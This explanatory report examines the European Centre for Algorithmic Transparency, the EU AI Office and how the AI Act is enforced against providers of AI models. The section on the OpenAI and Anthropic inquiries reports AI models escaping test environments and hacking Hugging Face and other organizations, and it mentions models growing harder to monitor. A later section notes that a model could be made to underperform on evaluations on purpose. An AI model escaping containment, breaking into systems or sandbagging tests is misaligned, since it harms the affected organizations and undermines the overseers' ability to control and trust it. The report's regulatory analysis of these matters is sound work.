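# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

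## What is ECAT, and how does it differ from the AI Office?

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of scientists and technical experts inside the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union. Its staff study the software that large online platforms and search engines use to rank search results, recommend videos and remove posts. The Commission opened ECAT in Seville, Spain, in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

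The AI Office is another part of the Commission, set up about a year after ECAT. It carries out the Commission's tasks under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems and models. On the Commission's behalf, its staff can investigate a company that develops an AI model, evaluate the model and ask the company to fix any problems. ECAT's staff give advice and technical help but have no powers of their own over any company.

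ECAT and the AI Office differ because they belong to different parts of the Commission. ECAT is part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which advises the policy departments but has no enforcement role. The AI Office is part of one of those policy departments, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). DG CONNECT also runs the Commission's DSA cases, and ECAT helps it with them.

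### What the DSA requires of the largest services

The DSA applies to every digital service that connects consumers to goods, services or content, but its heaviest duties fall on "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines". The Commission gives these designations to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. There were 24 such services in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), an annual account of what DSA supervision costs. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search are among them. The Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026 and ChatGPT in August 2026.

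A company that runs such a service must assess its "systemic risks" in writing, take measures against them, and submit to an independent audit. The European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023), published on the day ECAT opened, describes risks ranging from the spread of illegal content and disinformation to effects on media freedom, gender-based violence and the mental health of minors. The Commission oversees this process, and only the Commission, not national regulators, may enforce these systemic duties.

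By the end of 2025, the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. That year it sent companies more than 80 requests for information and imposed the first fine under the law, €120 million on X. The companies pay for the supervision through annual fees, which totalled €54.8 million in 2025.

The weak point in this design is that the regulator lacks the company's knowledge of its own system. A platform's engineers can see how the recommender ranks posts, while an official in Brussels has only the company's description of it. Commission staff recognized this problem before the DSA became law and proposed ECAT as the remedy. The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2022), a July presentation to national experts, listed "information asymmetries" among the core difficulties of holding algorithms to account.

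### How ECAT works

That presentation defined the unit's role as support for the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role", and Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) described it in nearly the same terms two years later. ECAT can tell DG CONNECT that a risk assessment looks inadequate or that a recommender behaves differently from how the company describes it. But ECAT is not a regulator, and the Commission decides whether to open a case or impose a fine.

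ECAT's experts start by reading the transparency reports and risk assessments that companies submit, along with the auditors' reports on them. They are largely looking for gaps, such as a risk the company has passed over or a safeguard for which it offers no evidence. ECAT also helps to frame the technical questions that the Commission puts to platforms, according to FedScoop's *Europe’s fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*, an American reporter's account of a visit to Seville in late 2024. Precise questions matter because a company can answer a vague one about its ranking system truthfully and reveal very little.

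Investigators next run technical tests, some of which they can do without the company's help. ECAT's August 2024 newsletter featured an example by outside researchers. Debbie Ging of Dublin City University and colleagues set up fake accounts of young men on YouTube Shorts and TikTok and recorded what the two services recommended. Every account received misogynistic or otherwise toxic content within 26 minutes, whether or not the researchers had used it to seek out such content. This content made up 61.5% of recommendations on the YouTube accounts and 34.7% on the TikTok accounts. Such a test shows what a recommender serves to a certain kind of user, but not why it does so or whether the company knew.

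The Commission can order inspections of a company's systems, and ECAT's experts assist with them. The experts also advise on procedures for data access, both for regulators, who need data for their cases, and for independent researchers, who have a right under the DSA to request platform data to study systemic risks.

The last part of ECAT's job is research. The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), the unit's current mission statement, emphasizes recommender systems and ways of identifying and measuring systemic risks. This research also supports enforcement. One ECAT researcher told FedScoop that the biggest challenge was the lack of any standard method for evaluating algorithms, so the team often has to develop a method before it can measure anything.

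Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies algorithms' effects on society, told the same reporter that ECAT's publications were mostly systematic reviews and traditional academic work, which were useful but not groundbreaking and did not draw on its privileged access to platforms. She allowed that there might be legal reasons for this. That seems right, because ECAT cannot publish findings from a live investigation, so its papers are a poor guide to its work on cases.

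### The TikTok case

The same secrecy makes it hard to show what ECAT did in any one investigation. In its August newsletter, ECAT said its team had spent the summer "contributing to case investigations" (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2024). It also reported news of two cases, one against X and one over a TikTok rewards programme, but did not describe its work on either.

It gave more detail about the work of one researcher, Astrid Bertrand, who had joined ECAT at the start of that year. She described gathering scientific evidence on social media addiction, particularly on the design features that feed it and the design changes that might reduce it. In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA. It found that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools and that parental controls required time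 and skill from parents. It considered that TikTok should change the service's basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender system.

Bertrand's subject closely matches the Commission's findings. This is probably the nearest thing in the public record to a documented ECAT contribution, but it is still an inference. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* points out that the Commission has not published the legal records behind its DSA investigations, and the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential.

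### How big is ECAT?

ECAT is small, with 35 full-time staff in late 2024 according to FedScoop. The Commission's cost reports give no separate figure for ECAT, only a total for everyone who works on supervising the largest services, which was about 138 full-time equivalents in 2025. The original plan was for about thirty people, ten initial researchers and some twenty recruits, most of them in Seville, with supporting sites in Ispra, Italy, and in Brussels. According to *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*, a notice from the Spanish government agency Invest in Spain, the first ten were to come from AI Watch, the JRC's observatory of artificial intelligence. This bears on the AI Act because ECAT, though set up to study platforms, would start with people who had been studying AI.

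DG CONNECT's agreement with ECAT for support in investigations and enforcement cost €7 million in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That was about 15% of the Commission's spending on supervision funded by the companies' fees. The figure for 2025 was €1 million, or a little over 2%. In that year the EU's intellectual property office received five times as much for its expertise on counterfeits and similar infringements. Neither report explains the drop. DG CONNECT may now rely less on ECAT, as it recruited heavily in 2025, including data scientists. The drop could equally reflect when payments under a longer agreement fell due, and one year's figure is not enough to tell.

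### The AI Office

The AI Office has a firmer legal basis than ECAT. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it within DG CONNECT, a Commission department, with effect from 21 February 2024. The EU's legislators had reached a political deal on the AI Act the previous December but had not yet adopted it, and the Commission wanted preparations to start at once. The Office is not an independent agency, and the powers it exercises are the Commission's.

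The decision gives the AI Office some of the same kinds of tasks as ECAT, but with a different subject, AI models. The Office is to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating the models' capabilities, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible breaches of the rules and help prepare the Commission's decisions. The decision also names ECAT as a partner in evaluation and testing.

By spring 2026 the Office had more than 125 staff in six units, along with a lead scientific advisor and an advisor on international affairs, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. That makes it several times the size of ECAT, but the comparison overstates its enforcement capacity because the headcount also covers its work promoting AI in Europe. Only two of the units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", have names that point to the AI Act's rules. The other four deal with robotics,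 innovation policy, health and AI for the good of society.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans the practices in the highest category outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine of these, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, the next category, are legal but subject to strict requirements. These include software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems mostly face transparency duties, and the many remaining systems face hardly any duties.

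This scheme fits a product with a known use but fits a general-purpose AI model badly. The model behind a chatbot can write a poem, screen a job applicant or explain a chemical reaction, and its developer cannot know which a customer will want. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for such models. Their providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some models are so capable, or reach so many people, that the Act classes them as models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

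The phrase "systemic risk" appears in both laws, with different meanings. In the DSA, it refers to how a service's design and use affect its users and public life. An addictive video feed is a typical concern. In the AI Act, the risk comes from the model itself, and a typical concern is a model that could help someone build a weapon. Both laws regulate in a similar way, with the company assessing its own risks and acting on them, and the Commission checking its work.

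The AI Act is taking effect in stages. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, added this prohibition and widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems. Providers of AI models have had to meet their obligations since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, carry out its own evaluations and impose sanctions.

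So the Commission now needs people who can test AI models and judge whether a company's account of its own risks is accurate. ECAT has done similar work on platforms since 2023. In the call for its *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026), held in Seville in November, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency asked mainly for research on how generative AI changes the risks of platforms and search engines, but also allowed contributors to discuss the AI Act. Yet the unit's mission statement, dated four weeks after the new enforcement powers began, mentions only the DSA. The AI Office has also had a mandate to build its own testing expertise from the start, unlike DG CONNECT's DSA teams when the DSA was new. Does ECAT, which was set up to inspect platforms, also have a role in enforcing the AI Act's rules on AI models?

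## What part does the law give ECAT in enforcing the AI Act?

ECAT's only role in enforcing the AI Act is to help the AI Office. This role comes from a single sentence in the European Commission's 2024 decision creating the Office. The sentence tells the Office to work with other Commission departments, "notably" with ECAT on "the evaluation and testing of general-purpose AI models and systems". The phrase covers both the models and the products built on them, such as chatbots.

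The sentence, in Article 5(2)(a), is an internal instruction to cooperate. It does not set out what ECAT must do or when the AI Office must ask for help, and it gives ECAT no power over companies. The decision gives the AI Office staff from DG CONNECT and money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, but provides no staff or money for ECAT. The Commission could also drop the arrangement without a vote in the European Parliament, because the decision is its own.

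The AI Act doesn't mention ECAT or the JRC in its chapter on governance or its section on supervising the developers of AI models. The AI Omnibus did not change this, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 64 requires the Commission to build up its AI expertise through the AI Office, and Article 88 requires it to entrust enforcement of the rules on AI models to the same Office.

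Two provisions leave some room for ECAT to help enforce the Act. Article 3(47) turns every reference to the AI Office into a reference to the Commission, and Article 88 leaves the Commission free to organize its own work. ECAT's staff work for the Commission, so these provisions do not appear to stop the Commission from having them test a model, though they do not require it to.

ECAT's mission page covers only the DSA, which suggests that testing models has not become a regular part of ECAT's job. But the page has no legal force, and it could leave out occasional help to the AI Office.

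### Is ECAT a member of the AI Board?

The Commission's website describes a larger role for ECAT on the AI Board than the law gives it. The Board is a group of national representatives that coordinates how member states apply the AI Act and advises the Commission. According to the Commission's page on the AI Office, as it stood in May 2026, the Board includes representatives of each member state and of ECAT.

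Under Article 65 of the Act, ECAT cannot be a member of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of one representative from each member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, takes part as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board may invite other bodies case by case, so ECAT could attend a meeting as a guest.

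The error probably comes from an older version of the page. In 2024 the European Commission wrote that the AI Office worked closely with the Board "formed by Member State representatives and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency". The wording can mean either that the Office works with both the Board and ECAT, which fits the law, or that ECAT sits on the Board. Whoever rewrote the page seems to have read it the second way.

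### How a case over an AI model would run

A case can start with the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires a majority of the panel to back an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it. If the Office decides to act, three panel members advise the Commission on what to do. The Office can also act without an alert, for instance after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model.

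Under the same regulation, the JRC and the AI Office jointly run the panel's secretariat. The work is mostly administrative, such as checking experts for conflicts of interest and handling requests from national authorities. The regulation does not specify which JRC unit should do this work. ECAT could supply some of the staff, but no rule requires it to.

The next step is a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand documents from the model's provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the provider trained it. ECAT could help draft the technical questions and look for gaps in the answers,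 as it does in DSA cases.

If the answers are insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the Board. The 2024 decision names ECAT for this step. Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access. Earlier that year, EU institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier promised only that the Commission would make sure it got access, "if needed", once the new powers began.

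*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, now allows the European Commission to demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can get at least as much access as the provider's employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

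That regulation also has detailed rules for choosing outside experts. The Commission can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire contractors through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert can keep sensitive information secure. The provider can object to the choice.

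The regulation mentions neither ECAT nor the JRC, but ECAT's staff could probably still join an evaluation without going through the selection procedure for experts. The rules on experts are for outsiders who carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf, and ECAT is already part of the Commission.

After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the provider under Article 93 to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. ECAT could advise whether a proposed fix works, for example by repeating the test that exposed the problem.

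Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. ECAT could supply evidence or help answer the provider's technical objections, but the Commission makes the decision.

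### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

The first high-profile case under these rules has reached the stage of information requests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organizations during testing. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the AI Act.

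In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in particular. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

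Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that in early December a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies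 once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The wording of the exemption seems to favour Scannell for an unreleased model, but the exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on the market. If the Commission loses this dispute, the case may never reach an evaluation, which is when the AI Office is supposed to work with ECAT.

As far as the coverage shows, the Commission has not publicly given ECAT a role in these inquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, credited "our AI Office" with the requests in an October speech, and she discussed the rise in such incidents with the scientific panel. Bot Mutiny's account of both does not mention ECAT. This is only weak evidence that ECAT is not involved, because the Commission rarely identifies the technical staff behind a DSA case either.

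The subject is a better reason to doubt that ECAT has a leading role. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) says that one of the main topics is whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. That is a cybersecurity question, while ECAT's experience is with recommender systems and search engines.

### Who else can test models?

The AI Office has its own evaluators. Its AI Safety unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, had earlier reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. By either count, the team is about as big as ECAT. If ECAT lent the unit ten people, the unit would grow by more than a quarter and ECAT would shrink by about as much.

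Apart from issuing alerts, the scientific panel's members help develop evaluation methods and advise on which models pose systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out an evaluation. They serve two-year terms and cannot work for a provider. But they are advisers the Commission calls on for particular tasks, so they cannot replace a permanent testing team.

For more specialized work, the AI Office can hire contractors. Its call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety includes a contract on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission's answers to companies' questions. For cybersecurity, DG CONNECT can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. Both the contractors and ENISA are closer to the subject of the current inquiries than ECAT is.

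Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which will also give independent technical advice to the Commission, the Board and national authorities. The article does not name ECAT. ECAT has relevant experience, but it would be awkward for it to give the Commission independent advice because it is part of the Commission.

Critics doubt that this is enough. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about the computing power used or a model's results in safety tests. As Uuk summarizes the letter, they did not propose where in the Commission to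 put this capacity.

Virkkunen had already been asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. According to Agence Europe, she replied that from August 2026 companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. Her reply addresses legal powers more than staffing, and the right to access a model's weights is of little use without people who know how to examine them.

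The Commission has also asked for more staff. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of Commission slides for national officials, lists 53 additional full-time posts, 15 of which the Commission could fill by moving existing staff. But the Commission wanted these posts for the AI Office's new powers over AI systems under the AI Omnibus, so they will not necessarily help the people who test models.

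### How far do ECAT's skills carry over?

Providers of the most advanced models must address five main kinds of large-scale harm, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights.

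ECAT's experience fits the last two best. Its researchers could pose as users of different ages, sexes or political views and compare a chatbot's answers, much as others have used fake accounts to test recommenders. If the chatbot gave worse job advice to women, or encouraged lonely users to depend on it, that should show up over many conversations.

Some of the work would still be new. A recommender chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own answers and may answer the same question differently each time. Testers would have to repeat each question many times and find a reliable way to grade the answers.

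Testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks has much less in common with auditing a platform. It takes a biologist to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen. Testing hacking ability requires security experts, realistic targets and an environment that the model cannot escape. ECAT's mission page lists no work of this kind, although individual staff may have relevant backgrounds.

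ECAT's experience in checking companies' risk assessments is useful for all five risks, but its experts would need a specialist's help to judge technical claims about weapons or cyberattacks.

### The case for and against using ECAT

The Commission singled out ECAT for this work in 2024, the only published position in favour of using it. The other arguments are inferences. ECAT's staff already work for the Commission, have no ties to model providers that the Commission would need to vet through an expert selection, and know how to compare a company's description of a system with its behaviour. The AI Safety unit has only 36 people, so even a small loan of staff would help.

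The case against ECAT working on the AI Act is also inferred, though from published figures and legal texts. ECAT is small, and its DSA workload grows as the Commission opens cases and designates more services. The Commission would also presumably need to fund AI Act work from a budget other than the platforms' fees.

Shared work could also make it unclear who is responsible. If ECAT and the AI Office tested the same model and disagreed about the result, the 2024 decision would not settle whose view should prevail. A provider would still know whom to challenge, because the Commission would impose any fine. The two teams could reduce this internal difficulty by agreeing beforehand that the AI Office chooses the tests and approves the findings.

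These objections are stronger against a permanent role for ECAT than against lending a few of its experts for a single evaluation. Those experts would be most useful in an evaluation of manipulation or discrimination.

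## What has the Joint Research Centre contributed to the AI Act?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), ECAT's parent, has published much more about the AI Act than ECAT has. Its main contribution is a set of studies by outside experts on how to decide which AI models fall under the Act's rules. JRC researchers have also written a paper with the AI Office on how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand, and have advised on technical standards for high-risk systems. None of this work binds the Commission.

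### Which models does the Act cover?

The Commission has to know whether a model is general-purpose and whether it carries systemic risk before it applies the rules on AI models. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks competently, but gives no way to measure either. The preamble adds only that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (weights) and was trained on a large amount of data.

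Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach. The law presumes a high impact through reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users is also a criterion, but the annex sets no figure for it.

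The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, said that the AI Office would clarify the classification with the help of research by the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The JRC had already carried out an internal study and concluded that the subject needed more work. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts in close collaboration with the AI Office, and in October 2025 it announced the six resulting studies. The JRC's editors wrote in a preface that the studies give their authors' opinions, not the position of the Commission or the editors.

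### How to count training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate how much computation went into a model. The first uses the model's design:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more.

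Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is quite accurate here.

The second method uses the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

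Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Developers typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, Meta's chips would have reached the Act's threshold after about 18 days and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after about 67 days.

In a sample of 23 models, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A large gap between the two figures could indicate a mistake or underreporting.

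Deciding which computation to count is harder. The study proposes counting whatever directly updates the final model's parameters, or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and choosing a move took about 540 times as much computation as learning from it. Both would count, because the games were useful mainly for training that particular program. Computation used to generate text with another AI model would not count, since other developers could reuse the text. But the study notes that this is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count.

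Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so the regulator can concentrate on the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below it. Their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. That range is too wide to justify any particular threshold, but it supports their other recommendation, a review twice a year.

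More fundamentally, compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. The study cites a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that added only about 2% to its compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also objected to the Act's reliance on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds", which it saw as a departure from technologically neutral regulation.

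### How to score a model's capabilities

An alternative is to test the models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) ran 33 models on four existing tests, which cover academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine the four results into the weighted score that best captures the differences between the models.

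A model's score is the weighted sum of its four test results minus a constant, 5.25. The science questions have the largest weight, 3.27, and programming has the smallest, 1.98.

The regulator would choose a reference model on the border of "high-impact capabilities" and use its score as the threshold. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. Here is the calculation for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B:

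| Test | Weight | GPT-4o result | GPT-4o points | Llama result | Llama points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 | 0.732 | 1.90 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 | 0.359 | 1.17 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 | 0.452 | 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 | 0.829 | 1.64 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 | | 0.51 |

With unrounded weights, the scores are 0.99 and 0.52. Llama therefore falls short of the reference model, although its training compute is well above the Act's threshold.

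DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows the opposite problem. It scored 1.83, far above GPT-4o. But DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold. The presumption would not cover this model, so the Commission would have to designate it under Annex XIII.

The ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any one of the four tests, but it was much more sensitive to how they ran the tests. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose to escape the stricter rules. The study proposes prescribing the test procedure in detail and letting the regulator's result prevail if the regulator gets much better performance with the same methods.

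The tests and the reference model also go out of date quickly, so the study recommends updating them every six months. By July 2025, according to the study, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was already a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than these, so a regulator could reuse the study's method but not its numbers.

### What makes a model general-purpose?

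Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to measure generality through four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They use more than 16,000 test questions, and an AI model has rated how much of each ability each question requires. The tested model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. The regulator could average the levels and compare the result with a threshold.

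GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 2.30 on this scale, Llama 3.1 405B 3.73, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities, but suggest that 4.0 matches what experts would intuitively call general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes, but its score in their own table is slightly too low, while a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters passes with 4.13. A rule that excluded GPT-4o would be hard to defend, since it is the kind of model the legislators had in mind.

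Another of the six studies uses the same four abilities to assess models that a company has modified after release. The regulator would measure each ability in the original and modified versions and add up the differences. If three abilities changed by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the fourth stayed the same, the total would be 0.6. The modified version would count as a new model if the total exceeded a threshold, which the study again leaves open.

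### Should popularity or harmful behaviour count?

A model can cause large-scale harm without being among the most capable. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that a political or cultural bias too slight to matter in one conversation can shift public opinion if millions of people use the model. They define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and propose that companies offering access to models report their number of users every month.

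Röttger and colleagues expect that a company would have to report once it had thousands of users, and that a model's reach would become relevant to systemic risk at millions of users. This resembles the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, but the DSA counts the users of a service rather than a model. Counting a model's users is more complicated because many companies can offer the same model, and one business customer may be running a chatbot for thousands of people. Adding up the reports from all of these companies would solve most of this problem, but would count some people twice.

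*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) adds tests of harmful behaviour, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack. All models would first take cheap tests of general capability and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a certain level, or that companies planned to use in sensitive fields such as medicine, would then take more demanding safety tests. Vanschoren considers the existing tests fairly mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control.

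### What did the Commission take up?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared in July 2025, three months before the six studies. The JRC says the experts' work informed the guidelines, and they did give input during the consultation. It is unclear which passages, if any, the experts influenced.

The closest match is on training compute. The guidelines allow both methods of estimating it, from the hardware and from the model's design. Under the guidelines, providers should also estimate compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues had also recommended a first notification before training.

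The Commission chose a much simpler test of generality than one based on four abilities. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's earlier working paper had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Llama 3.1 405B took 380 times as much compute to train as the final threshold.

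The Commission also chose compute over behaviour as the test for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not introduce monthly user reports, and they leave the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. Guidelines cannot change that threshold, because doing so requires a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council can block.

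The Commission's choices are understandable, because a company can work out its training compute from its own records before the model exists, whereas a capability test needs a finished model and invites disputes over how to run it. But the DeepSeek-V3 example shows the drawback of relying on compute. The studies could still help the Commission when it designates models individually or reviews the threshold.

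### How much testing can a regulator demand?

EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, including when it requires a company to test a model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) explains what this could mean in practice. The paper came out of a series of workshops at the AI Office.

A test must first be suitable, meaning it must reveal enough about the risk in question. For example, it should reflect real conditions and be neither so easy nor so hard that all models get similar results. It must also be necessary, so the regulator may not require it if a less burdensome test would reveal as much. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh what the test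 reveals.

Mougan and colleagues picture this as a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. The regulator can discard any test if another one is at least as effective and less burdensome. The remaining tests form a curve on which more effective tests are always more burdensome, and the regulator has to choose a point on it.

They illustrate the choice with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, partly because it shows the model the sections of code that contain the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this respect, but a pass is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval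 and use the others only if the results, or other evidence, suggested a higher risk.

This means the AI Office should not routinely use its new power to demand a model's weights. If testers can learn as much through the interface that ordinary customers use, the Office should choose that instead. It can ask for more when the company is large or the model appears more dangerous.

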